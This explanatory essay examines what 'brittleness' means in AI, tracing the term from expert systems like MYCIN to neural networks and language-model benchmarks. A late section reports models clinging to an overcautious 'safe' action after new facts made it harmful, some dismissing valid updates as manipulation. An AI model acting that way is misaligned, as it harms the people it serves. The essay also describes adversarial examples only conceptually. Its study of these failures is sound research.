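# Brittleness in machine learning: what the term means and whether neural networks fit it

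## The two-part definition and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, a brittle system works well under some conditions and fails badly outside them. Researchers have used the word since the 1980s, first for programs that follow hand-written rules and later for neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. It is nearly always a criticism, and the people who decide whether to allow an AI system into a car, an aircraft or a hospital may treat it as a reason to refuse.

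According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), calling a component brittle usually means that it is "highly functioning within some bounds" and "breaks readily when those bounds are exceeded". Lohn argued that it is uncertain whether deep neural networks fit either part of this definition. Within their bounds, the most celebrated image and speech systems of the time failed orders of magnitude more often than the software that regulators typically certify for critical uses. Outside those bounds, their accuracy mostly declined gradually, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of people facing the same inputs.

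If both denials are right, a neural network can't handle the most difficult inputs, and its performance declines gradually rather than suddenly as inputs get harder. The evidence for them is narrow, though. It comes from a handful of image classifiers and one speech recogniser, all older than the language models that most people now mean by AI.

### Where the word comes from

The metaphor comes from the study of materials. Glass is brittle because it snaps with hardly any bending, whereas a copper wire stretches and deforms before it breaks. Brittle materials can still be strong, and some ceramics carry a heavy load until they fracture. The metaphor therefore includes both halves of the definition, strength up to a limit and then a sudden break. Unlike the definition, it also implies that the break comes without warning, because a brittle object hardly bends first.

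John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called expert systems brittle in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). Expert systems are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had first planned, and that they usually did not recognise their own limitations and so gave no warning of them. He attributed both problems to a lack of common sense.

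Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted an earlier version of McCarthy's passage and used the word more broadly, for large programs that fail on problems their builders had not foreseen. Their main example is a single rule in a medical program. If the doctor asks a patient "do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, the program concludes that the patient has X. The rule works in many cases but leads to a wrong diagnosis when the patient lies. A programmer can patch the rule with an "unless" clause, but must then list everything a patient might lie about and revise the list as new failures appear. Patients who lie are an ordinary part of medicine, so this failure is unforeseen but within the program's domain. The word has thus covered both unforeseen problems and problems outside a program's domain almost from the start.

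Two years later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) wrote that first-generation expert systems operate on "a high plateau of knowledge and competence" and then fall off it precipitously. People fall off too, they added, but a person's plateau is much broader and the fall more graceful, because layers of weaker, more general knowledge lie beneath the specific kind. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then what she knows of the manufacturer's other products, and finally switching the circuit off and on or hitting it. Expert systems had no such layers. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the hypothetical example of a skin-disease program that, given the details of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, might diagnose measles.

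The proposed solution was Cyc, a project to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that such programs lacked. By mid-2004 its database held more than 2.2 million facts and rules, and its builders thought they needed substantially more. Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues (2005) recalled in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* that enthusiasm for expert systems had faded long before then, arguably in part because the programs could not handle situations even slightly different from those their developers had imagined.

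Critics of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began using the word again in the late 2010s. *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool* (Heaven, 2019), an article in *Nature*, describes a view shared by many scientists, including Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. They saw deep networks as "fundamentally brittle", brilliant at what they do until they meet unfamiliar territory and break in unpredictable ways. This is the same pattern of plateau and cliff, applied thirty years later to a different technology. François Chollet, an engineer at Google, told Heaven that there was no fix for this brittleness.

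*The Surprising Brittleness of AI* (Cummings, 2020), written for company directors, is more concrete. Snow that partly covers a lane marking, or a branch across a road sign, can make a driverless car's vision software fail on a scene that any human driver would understand at once. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples of whatever went wrong, but Cummings doubted that this patching could ever catch up with the failures. The programmer adding "unless" clauses to a medical rule faced much the same problem. Lohn cited both articles as instances of the complaint.

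### An expert system that fits the picture

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis, shows why the two-part definition once seemed natural. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action. The physician typed short answers to questions about the patient's age, symptoms, laboratory results and suspected organisms. The program checked the rules one at a time against these answers. When a rule's pattern matched, the program carried out its action, which might be another question or a step towards a diagnosis. At the end, it printed a recommended course of antibiotics.

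Within its intended use, according to McCarthy, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists in bacterial disease working under the same format. However, if the physician entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, the program recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but with the diarrhoea untreated, the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

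Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explained in *Expert Systems* that MYCIN had rules linking symptoms to diseases and diseases to drugs, but no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment helps. Its concepts included bacteria, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. Nothing in the program connected a bacterium in the gut with a patient losing fluid, so it had no weaker, more general rule to use when the antibiotic rules were not enough.

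Some of MYCIN's failures beyond the limits of its knowledge were more harmful than others. When a user typed the name of a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but safe. The cholera advice was more dangerous because it looked exactly like good advice. Douglas Lenat gave a comic example of this in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the mid-1980s. If you ask the program about a broken bicycle, he said, it will tell you which kind of meningitis the bicycle probably has.

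So the definition fits a program like this rather well. Its edges are sharp because a rule either matches or does not, and a patient reader could work out roughly where they were because people wrote every rule. The program could not work this out itself, because the rules in such systems often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain. The danger this posed depended on the user. McCarthy expected a physician to know that cholera needs more than an antibiotic and to look elsewhere for the rest.

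Even in a narrow domain, good performance took a lot of work. R1, a program that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer orders, started in 1980 with about 750 rules and made so many mistakes that the company almost cancelled the project three times. Bobrow and colleagues estimated that the further work took more than 50 person-years. By then R1 had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97% of the orders for one family of machines. The early version had very narrow bounds but performed poorly inside them, so it was not brittle in the two-part sense, which requires a system to perform well within its bounds.

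### The vocabulary of machine learning

A neural network learns from examples, without anyone writing rules for it. An image classifier, for example, learns to name the main object in a photograph, such as a lion, a library or an airliner. It consists of many layers of simple units, and each unit passes a signal to the next layer according to the numerical strength of its connections. In training, engineers run a very large collection of labelled photographs, commonly ImageNet, through the network and adjust the connection strengths a little each time, until the last layer reliably gives the right label.

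Before training starts, the engineers set aside some photographs as the held-out test set. The classifier's test accuracy is the share of these photographs that it labels correctly after training. Holding them out is meant to catch a network that has merely memorised its training pictures. But the held-out photographs are almost always drawn at random from the same collection as the training data. They are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source and have the same proportions of lions, close-ups and sunny afternoons.

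Photographs from a different source than the training data are out-of-distribution, or OOD. For example, a classifier trained on pictures that people chose to put online might be used with a motion-triggered camera in a game reserve, which will photograph lions at night, from behind and half out of the frame. The change between training data and the data in use is called distribution shift. It can occur even if every kind of picture in use also appeared in training. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier correctly labels 98% of daylight pictures and 70% of night pictures, and that one test picture in twenty shows a night scene. Test accuracy is then 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70%, or 96.6%. If half of the pictures from the reserve are night scenes, accuracy there is 84% because the mixture is different, although the network and its accuracy on each kind of picture are the same.

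A corruption is a type of shift in which something non-malicious degrades the picture. For example, a dirty lens blurs it, a cheap sensor adds noise, or dusk darkens it. Corruptions are convenient for research because an experimenter can apply them to ordinary test photographs in controlled amounts, as Lohn did to see how fast accuracy falls.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In 2013 Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a photograph could cause such errors. In Heaven's example, a network that had correctly identified a lion labels the altered picture a library, though a person still sees a lion. Researchers later put four small black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a vision system classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

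Researchers disagree about whether such attacks are evidence of brittleness. Hendrycks and others regarded them as the most striking evidence of it, understandably, because the altered picture is almost identical to one the network gets right. If this counts as a sudden drop in performance, it happens very close to inputs the network handles well. Lohn counted adversarial examples as a special case of OOD inputs but set vulnerability to attack somewhat apart from certification. Anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one, and nobody calls cars brittle for that reason. Attacks also differ from natural conditions such as snow, which don't adapt to defeat a classifier.

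That argument is sound about frequency. Such finely tuned alterations will be very rare where there is no attacker, so a safety estimate for that setting can give them little weight. But they do show that an input isn't necessarily safe just because it closely resembles familiar ones.

A held-out test score is a poor guide to performance in other conditions, partly because the mixture of easy and hard pictures changes. The test set may also contain no pictures of the condition that matters. A model tested only on photographs without snow could perform well or badly in snow, whatever its score.

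A less obvious reason is also what the network learns in training. Heaven explains that a classifier may learn to recognise aircraft by patches of colour, texture or background if these predict the label as well as wings do. Suppose one network relies on the wings and another on the blue sky behind them. Both get nearly the same score on a held-out set where nearly every aircraft is in the air, but only the first still works on aircraft parked in front of a hangar. Adding more test pictures from the original collection would not separate the two, because the sky is a good clue in those as well.

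### What a user of the definition has to settle

MYCIN's bounds were fairly clear, covering certain infections and the organisms in its rules. An image classifier's bounds could be its training distribution, all photographs of objects on its list of labels, or the conditions in which a buyer means to use it. The choice can determine whether a failure counts as brittleness. If a car fails on a snow-covered lane marking and the bounds follow a training set from a sunny region, the failure is brittleness because the snow falls outside them. If the bounds are the roads where the car is sold, the snow falls inside them and the same failure is ordinary unreliability.

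The definition also needs a standard for "works well", and the obvious standards conflict. According to Lohn, the best classifiers outperformed people on ImageNet by 2020 but still misclassified more than one image in a hundred, which is far too many for most critical equipment. That record would count as a high plateau to someone sorting holiday photographs but not to an aviation regulator.

Finally, the definition needs a threshold for how steeply performance must fall to count as breaking. Some decline is unavoidable, since a heavily blurred photograph contains less information than a sharp one, and people do worse on it too. Judging brittleness therefore requires a measure of how much conditions have changed and, preferably, data on how people perform on the same inputs. Without these, people who disagree about whether a system is brittle can each read the same performance curve as support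 for their view.

These choices affect whoever must approve a system. With conventional software for automatic braking, designers decide in advance how the car will respond to each sensor reading, and a reviewer can inspect those decisions in the code. A neural network's response to a particular scene is determined only when the car meets that scene, after certification. If the two-part definition holds, the approver's job is mainly to find the boundary and keep the system inside it. Cummings said slow driverless shuttles in protected environments may be worthwhile even with flawed technology.

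If Lohn is right, restricting a system to conditions like those in its training data is not enough, because it may still fail too often there. Leaving those conditions would not necessarily be disastrous, so barring the system from all unfamiliar conditions could rule out a usable system. The approver then has to estimate how often real conditions will differ from the training data, by how much, and how many errors the system will make at each level of difference. Sometimes this estimate is unavoidable because the system has to act in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger when the road looks unfamiliar, so it has to swerve or keep going.

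## Competing definitions of brittleness

The two-part definition is one of several in use, and people often mix them. The glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* defines a brittle system as one that may work well in good circumstances but "breakdown dramatically when given slightly unexpected inputs". By this definition, performance starts out good, the loss is large, and a slight change is enough to cause it. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A speech recogniser could be mediocre in a quiet room and useless in a noisy one, losing a lot of performance without ever having been good. An image classifier could score 99% and still change its answer for some pictures when someone crops a few pixels off the edge, even though its average accuracy barely changes.

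Definitions of brittleness differ in which of these claims they include. Evidence against one definition may therefore leave another untouched.

### Collapse past a limit

*Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) turned the metaphor from materials science into a formula. The formula uses a curve of a system's performance as some condition changes, such as the load on a network. Designers specify a tolerance, the range of that condition in which the system is supposed to work. The area under the curve inside the tolerance is the system's hardness, H, and the area outside it is its ductility, D. Brittleness is H divided by D, so a system that performs well inside its tolerance and poorly outside it gets a high score.

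Most of the examples are communications networks. In one, a computer sends a packet of data and waits for an acknowledgement before sending the next. If none arrives within a set time, it sends the packet again. A long waiting time works well when packets are mostly late, because it avoids needless repeats. When packets are mostly lost, performance drops quickly because the computer keeps waiting for acknowledgements that won't come.

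Bush and colleagues described brittle behaviour as "a sudden and steep decline in performance", but the ratio does not measure how sudden or steep the decline is. For example, two systems might both perform at full level, 1, across a tolerance two units wide, so that H = 2. Beyond the tolerance, the first keeps working perfectly for another unit and then drops to zero. The second declines in a straight line and reaches zero after two units. The area outside the tolerance is 1 in both cases (a square in the first, a triangle in the second), so both have a brittleness of 2, even though only the first declines suddenly.

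The ratio doesn't depend on the level of performance either. Suppose the ranges inside and outside the tolerance are equally wide. A system that averages 0.99 inside and 0.33 outside has a brittleness of 3, and so does one that averages 0.60 inside and 0.20 outside. The second system would fail the first half of the two-part definition by almost any standard.

This measure of brittleness depends heavily on where the designers set the tolerance. If a system works perfectly for three units and then stops, its brittleness is 2 with a specified tolerance of two units and 0.5 with a tolerance of one. With a tolerance of three units, D is zero and the ratio is infinite. This is partly reasonable, because a rope rated at a third of the load it can hold is less likely to snap in use. But it also means that a manufacturer can lower a system's measured brittleness by specifying a smaller tolerance,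 without changing the system.

The areas make more sense in the same paper's formula for a system's overall usefulness. The formula multiplies H by the probability that conditions stay within tolerance and by the value of normal operation, does the same with D for conditions outside tolerance, and adds the two results. Overall usefulness depends on how much the system still does past the limit, so the formula can leave out the shape of the curve. Calling the ratio of the two areas brittleness is a problem because the word is supposed to mean a sudden fall.

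In their simulations, Bush and colleagues used brittleness in another sense, as the rate at which performance falls with distance past the limit. A component with an input performance of 1 and a brittleness of 0.5 drops to 0.5 one unit past the limit and to zero after two. Inside the limit, brittleness raises performance, in this case to 1.5. Bush and colleagues therefore assumed that more brittle components do better in normal conditions, so their simulations are not evidence that high performance and brittleness go together in real systems.

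Their vocabulary also distinguishes damage that a system recovers from when conditions improve from damage that lasts. None of the other definitions below makes this distinction, although it matters in practice. An image classifier with fixed weights works as well as before once the fog clears, but a program that has deleted the wrong files because of bad input does not get them back when the input improves.

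Since some decline is unavoidable, the curve also needs a baseline. *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (Pravin, Martino and colleagues, 2023) uses one to test image classifiers under external stress from adversarial examples and internal stress from removing some of the connection strengths. A network with every connection strength set to zero can't perform like the original, so the baseline varies with the amount of stress. Connection strengths count as fragile if removing them drops the network's performance below the baseline, and as robust if performance matches it. These labels apply to parts of a network, but the same kind of baseline would help with whole systems.

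### Systems that include people

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, has written about the brittleness of automation since 1987. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) describes brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its capacity to handle change. This resembles the second half of the two-part definition. However, Lohn applied that definition to a component, such as an image classifier, while Woods has in mind hospitals, power grids and space programmes, including the people who work in them.

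Such systems can change how they work when they reach a limit. After a major accident, for example, an emergency department might postpone routine cases and call in off-duty staff. Woods calls this capacity graceful extensibility and treats it as the opposite of brittleness. A system's limit therefore depends partly on how much spare capacity it has left. Saturation is the point at which current demands have used up all of that spare capacity, and even a small further event can cause a collapse. Woods therefore defines brittleness more practically, as having too little graceful extensibility to keep the risk of saturation under control.

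A component's accuracy curve can't disprove a claim that the whole system is brittle. In an invented example, a classifier processes 1,000 pictures an hour and passes those it can't label to a person, who can handle 25 an hour. As the weather worsens, the share it passes on rises gradually from 1% to 2% to 3%. The person can keep up with 10 and then 20 pictures an hour, but at 30 the queue grows by five every hour until the weather improves. The classifier has declined gradually, but the system has gone from keeping up to falling behind. Conversely, a vehicle whose camera suddenly fails may keep working if it has radar and can slow down.

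In the 2021 lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods said that systems are more brittle as designed than those responsible for them realise, but fail less often than this would suggest because people in various roles step in to fill the gaps. A good operating record may therefore reflect the operators' skill and hide the system's brittleness. If a company then automates the operators' work, it may remove what kept the system from collapsing.

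Some of the breakdowns Woods lists have little to do with inputs outside a familiar range. Groups within an organisation can pursue local goals that undermine each other, or an organisation can stick to an approach after evidence has emerged against it. Woods illustrates the second problem with the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Managers under pressure to keep to their schedule had discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

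The definition's weakness is that it is hard to test in advance. Whether a system has enough spare capacity depends on the demands it will face, and Woods is mostly concerned with surprises. He also regards the boundary itself as uncertain and always moving. An investigator can trace how a hospital ran out of capacity after it happens, but it is much harder to say beforehand that one hospital is twice as brittle as another. The definition gives a certifier who has to approve a particular classifier little guidance beyond that the classifier should not be assessed on its own.

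### Narrow assumptions

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Mary Cummings says brittleness occurs when an algorithm cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside "a narrow set of assumptions". Her example is a program that understands someone from New York City but not someone in Appalachia saying the same sentence.

A crash involving a driverless shuttle illustrates the point. A tractor-trailer ahead of the shuttle slowly backed up to get more room, and its driver expected the vehicle behind to back up too, as a human driver would have. The truck driver did not know that nobody was driving the shuttle or that it could not reverse. Nothing in the scene was hard to see, but the shuttle's designers had not planned for it to negotiate with another vehicle.

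Cummings attributes such failures to a lack of what psychologists call top-down reasoning, the use of expectations and experience to interpret what the senses detect. A driver who sees half a lane marking through the snow infers where the rest must be. On this account, an image classifier works only from the bottom up, by finding patterns in the pixels, and has no expectations to fill the gap. This would explain both a narrow range and a steep fall, but the definition requires only the narrow range. By that definition, the New York program is brittle whether it loses 5% or 95% of the words in Appalachia, as long as the loss counts as failing to adapt, and regardless of how well it does in New York.

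Every system rests on some assumptions, so this definition needs a standard for calling them "narrow". A program that reads only printed postcodes has a narrow job, but nobody would call it brittle for failing to read a letter. Calling a system brittle makes sense when its assumptions are narrower than the conditions in which someone plans to use it. Brittleness in this sense is a mismatch between a system and its purpose, so the same program could be brittle in a national call centre and adequate in a Manhattan office.

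In the same section of the article, Cummings gives a different description, in which brittleness occurs when the surroundings change and a vision algorithm can no longer recognise an object because of "some small perturbation". A small perturbation is a slight change to an input that the system would otherwise handle, whereas a regional accent is a whole class of inputs that the developers overlooked. Collecting recordings from Appalachia may well fix the accent problem. It is less clear what data to collect for small perturbations, because there are so many of them and the system already has plenty of nearly identical examples.

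### Changes that should not matter

Some researchers in automated driving define brittleness solely as sensitivity to small perturbations. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) call a neural network brittle if changes to an input that preserve its local meaning may cause large changes in the prediction. In one of their examples, pasting a guitar over a picture of a monkey makes the network detect a person. Adversarial examples and changes in lighting, weather or sensor noise can also cause large changes in the prediction.

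The four Bosch researchers also count instability over time as brittleness. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, and consecutive pictures are nearly identical, but the network may detect a pedestrian in one, miss her in the next and detect her again in the third. This causes problems for software that uses the detections, for instance to estimate where she is heading.

Abrecht and colleagues list brittleness as only one of fourteen safety concerns. They list separately the gap between training data and conditions on the road, and the gradual change in those conditions as seasons pass and new vehicles such as electric scooters appear. Under the two-part definition, these are the standard ways of leaving the bounds, and a resulting failure would be the standard case of brittleness. Two safety engineers using different definitions could therefore agree on everything a network does and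 still classify its failures differently.

This definition requires only that the output stay the same when the meaning does. It doesn't require bounds or good performance. A network that labels every object "road" meets the requirement perfectly, though it is useless and would be lethal in a car. Sensitivity therefore has to be reported together with accuracy.

### Measuring sensitivity in language models

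*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of this kind so far. It tested language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Six were multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the other two asked for short computer programs and for solutions to school mathematics problems.

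Romanou and colleagues made fifteen kinds of change to the prompts, in four groups. Six changed words or spacing: typing errors, missing function words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, words run together and words split in two. Three padded the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. Three added material, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional phrase. The last three used another language model to rephrase the question in different ways.

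All of these changes are meant to be semantics-preserving, meaning that the right answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to find it. For the four riskiest changes, a language model checked 2,400 altered multiple-choice questions and found five that a reader could no longer reliably answer. People who checked a smaller sample mostly agreed with the model. Not all of the changes are small, however. The standard setting for typing errors gives every word a 50% chance of being misspelled, which produces many more misspellings than an ordinary hurried message contains.

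To summarise the results, Romanou and colleagues record 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and ask how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from the wording. If Y is the score for one question in one version, then

Var(Y) = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question.

The first term is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The brittleness score, Π, is the second term divided by the total. For a model tested on several benchmarks, each term is summed over the benchmarks before the division.

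Π was about a half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Π is the share of the total variance that lies within questions, not an error rate, so a model that is rarely wrong can still have a high Π. Suppose a test has 100 questions in 10 versions each, and a model answers 90 questions correctly in every version and fails one version of each of the other 10. It gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, so its accuracy is 99% and the total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The variance within each of the 10 unstable questions is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which averages to 0.009 over all 100 questions. Π is therefore 0.009 / 0.0099, or about 0.91.

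A much worse model can have a lower score. If a model gets half of all answers right and Π is 0.5, the variance within questions is 0.125, about fourteen times as large as for the model with 99% accuracy. A model that always fails the same 50 questions and always passes the other 50 has a Π of zero. The score measures whether a model's errors are unstable or consistent, and it tends to be worst for models that make few errors. The amount of accuracy lost is a better measure for comparing models for practical purposes.

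The average loss was modest. The table below covers the six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. Romanou and colleagues report the drop from the most damaging change in each of the four groups of changes, then average these four drops. The last column instead averages the drops they report for all fifteen changes.

| Model | Accuracy on unchanged prompts (%) | Average of the worst drop in each group (points) | Average drop over all fifteen changes (points) |
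|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 74.0 | 5.13 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 3.57 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 6.63 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 4.60 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 4.23 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 5.72 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 11.45 | 4.7 |

The last two columns differ considerably. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces but only 0.2 points to spaces around punctuation, and it did slightly better than normal when the text was padded with spaces or line breaks. The worst case is more useful for judging the risk of an unlucky format, and the average is more useful for judging how much sloppy typing lowers scores overall. However, gains cancel losses in the average. Llama 3.1 8B would have looked worse in the last column if rephrasing the questions had not raised its accuracy by two or three points.

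Llama 3.1 8B also had the largest single drop in these tests, almost 22 points, when the prompt was enclosed in quotation marks. Some of that drop may reflect wrongly formatted answers rather than worse understanding, because the scoring program read only what the model put inside a special tag. When the prompt also included a few worked examples, adding the quotation marks lowered accuracy to 10.7%, well below what guessing would achieve on questions with four or five options. Many of the replies probably contained no answer in the required form.

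#### Does scale help?

Romanou and colleagues say that their results challenge the assumption that larger models trained on more data will stop being sensitive to wording, but their table supports a weaker claim. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion connection strengths halves the average worst drop, from 11.45 to 5.72 points. In the Qwen family, the largest model has the smallest drop, although the middle-sized model has a bigger drop than the smallest model. Claude Opus 4.5 has the smallest drop of all the models.

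Scale seems to reduce sensitivity to odd formatting without removing it, but to do rather little about misspelled and missing words. The worst padding lowered the smaller Llama 3.1 model's score by 21.6 points and the larger one's by 10.5. For changes to words, the drops were 9.4 and 7.1 points, a difference well within the uncertainty that comes from using only six benchmarks.

GPT-5 is the best evidence for the stronger claim, since its average worst drop is larger than that of the smallest Qwen model. But Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal thinking, which allows very little reasoning before it answers. It scored below the small Qwen model even on unchanged prompts, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5 with full reasoning. The version tested also dates from August 2025, more than a year before the paper. In a separate test, letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced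 the loss from typing errors, missing words and extra spaces only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Reasoning may therefore not help much, though this test covered only one model and one way of reasoning.

#### Rankings and larger failures

Small drops can still matter when a test is used to compare models. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six downloadable models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two neighbours is enough to count. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, averaged 0.91 with spaces around punctuation; swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives 0.94. With line breaks or quotation marks as padding, it was between 0.63 and 0.67, which reflects a substantial reordering. A one-point lead on a benchmark is probably not a reliable reason for a company to choose a model.

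Performance came much closer to collapse on programming tasks. When words in the prompt were altered, the share of problems Qwen 3 32B solved fell from 37% to 1%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 48% to 2%. The models often copied the alterations into their programs, for instance by writing a space in the middle of a variable name, which stops the program from running. It is debatable whether these changes count as semantics-preserving, because a split word is harmless in an English question but is an error in code. The check of 2,400 altered questions did not include the programming tasks. On the mathematics problems, padding the prompt lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 65% to 20% but raised Llama 3.3 70B's by 12 points.

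Romanou and colleagues also varied the amount of damage for two models. Performance fell fairly steadily as typing errors increased, but dropped more sharply once there were many quotation marks. Combining two kinds of change lowered Qwen 3 8B's score on one benchmark by up to about 45 points. These experiments come closest to the curves that the two-part definition needs, because they record performance as conditions get worse. The main score, Π, does not measure how performance changes as damage increases. It also depends on which changes are chosen, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, and harsher changes would make every model look more brittle.

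### Answers that should change but don't

A system can also fail by being too stable. Suppose a process on a company's file server is writing more data than usual during the hours when a compression job normally runs. The cautious response is to note it and wait for the engineer on call. Then a monitor shows that the process has encrypted over 4,000 files in 90 seconds and added ".locked" to their names, as ransomware does. Waiting is now harmful, so the right response is to stop the process at once.

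Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, use "brittle safety" to describe a language model that first chooses the safe action and sticks to it after new facts have made it harmful. To measure this, they took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from a safety benchmark and wrote an update for each that changes the best action. The Brittle Safety Rate is the share of the model's initially correct answers that it keeps after the update.

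Across twelve models, the average rate of sticking to the old answer after an update was 32.4% on the safety dilemmas and 15.1% on everyday commonsense questions with similar updates. Every model was more rigid on the safety dilemmas. In dilemmas about who should get a limited resource, every model chose correctly more than 90% of the time before the update, but the rate of sticking to the old answer ranged from 13.7% for Qwen 3 32B to 90.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. A good score on the original dilemmas barely predicted what a model would do when the facts changed.

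The main objection is that refusing to change course may be sensible. People who want a model to do something harmful often invent a reason why the usual rule doesn't apply, and a model would be unsafe if it believed every such story. Choi and Kwon reran the dilemmas on seven models to test how much the description of the update matters. The average rate of refusing to change course was 25.0% with the normal instructions, 22.5% when the instructions described the update as verified, and 44.4% when they described it as unverified. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the word "unverified" raised the rate from 17.2% to 78.1%. The higher figure is hard to see as a fault, since ignoring an unverified claim is often right.

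More than a fifth of the answers stayed wrong even when the instructions confirmed the update, so distrust can't explain all the errors. The models also generally understood the situation. When Choi and Kwon asked three of them what would happen if someone took the original action after the update, the models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of 320 brittle cases. In 76% of a sample of written explanations for wrong choices, the models rejected a type of action regardless of the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unusual in also dismissing the update as false or manipulative in 14 of 21 cases.

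It's unclear how common the problem is in actual use. The dilemmas are short texts with fixed options, and another language model wrote the updates, though people who checked 88 of them judged 94% to be valid. Choi and Kwon also wrote 24 more realistic scenarios, including the one with the file server, in which the new facts come from monitors and sensors. Models from six families seldom stuck to the outdated action in these scenarios. However, three safety filters given only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices, because "log and wait" looks harmless. A filter that was also given the state of the server or machine caught all of them.

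MYCIN's cholera advice was a mistake of this type. The sensitivity definition would miss it, because only changed answers count as failures under that definition. A program that always picks option B would be perfectly stable but have a Brittle Safety Rate of 100%. A program that picks at random among four options would have a rate of 25%, but its answers would often change for no reason. People want a system whose answer changes when the right answer changes and not otherwise, and testing for that takes both kinds of experiment.

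### What each definition requires

*Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026), a paper on models that make predictions from tables of data, argues that a single score can't capture brittleness because a prediction can be brittle in several distinct ways. For example, a prediction may stay the same despite the complete loss of one piece of evidence but change when several pieces become slightly less accurate. The paper therefore reports several measurements for each prediction, including the level of degradation at which it first changes.

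Whether a finding counts against calling neural networks brittle also depends on the definition. Lohn's finding that accuracy declines gradually is evidence against brittleness under definitions that require a sharp fall, provided those definitions apply to components. His finding that networks fail too often in familiar conditions is evidence against brittleness only under a definition that requires good performance in those conditions. The two-part definition is the only one in the table below that does. Neither finding would show that a network is insensitive to irrelevant changes or quick to respond to relevant ones.

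| Definition | Good performance inside the bounds | Sharp fall outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part definition, as Lohn states it | Required | Required |
| Bush and colleagues, description in words | Not required | Required |
| Bush and colleagues, ratio H/D | Not required | Not required |
| Woods, collapse of a whole system | Not required | Required |
| Cummings, narrow assumptions | Not required | Not required |
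| Abrecht and colleagues, sensitivity to irrelevant changes | Not required | Not required, but the output must change a lot |
| Romanou and colleagues, score Π | Not required | Not required |
| Choi and Kwon, brittle safety | Required only for the dilemma in question | Not required |

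## Where the bounds of a neural network lie

To test whether a system works within its bounds and breaks outside them, we need to know which inputs are within them. For MYCIN, a patient reader could roughly work this out from the rules. A neural network has no such rules. Researchers have defined its bounds by the training examples, the source of those examples, the point where the network starts to fail, or a document that describes the intended use. The same picture can be within the bounds under one of these definitions and outside them under another.

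### The hull of the training examples

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, every picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The training set is a cloud of such points.

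The convex hull of the cloud is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. On a map, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. More exactly, a picture x lies in the hull of the training pictures x₁, …, xₙ if it is a weighted average of them:

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where no α is negative and they add up to 1.

A prediction for a point inside the hull is interpolation, and one for a point outside it is extrapolation. Many people believe that neural networks are good at interpolation and bad at extrapolation. If so, the hull would be the boundary that the two-part definition needs. It also places every input clearly inside or outside. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a paper on models of atoms and molecules, presents the hull as one way to separate in-distribution from OOD inputs, but warns that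 with many dimensions it labels most points OOD.

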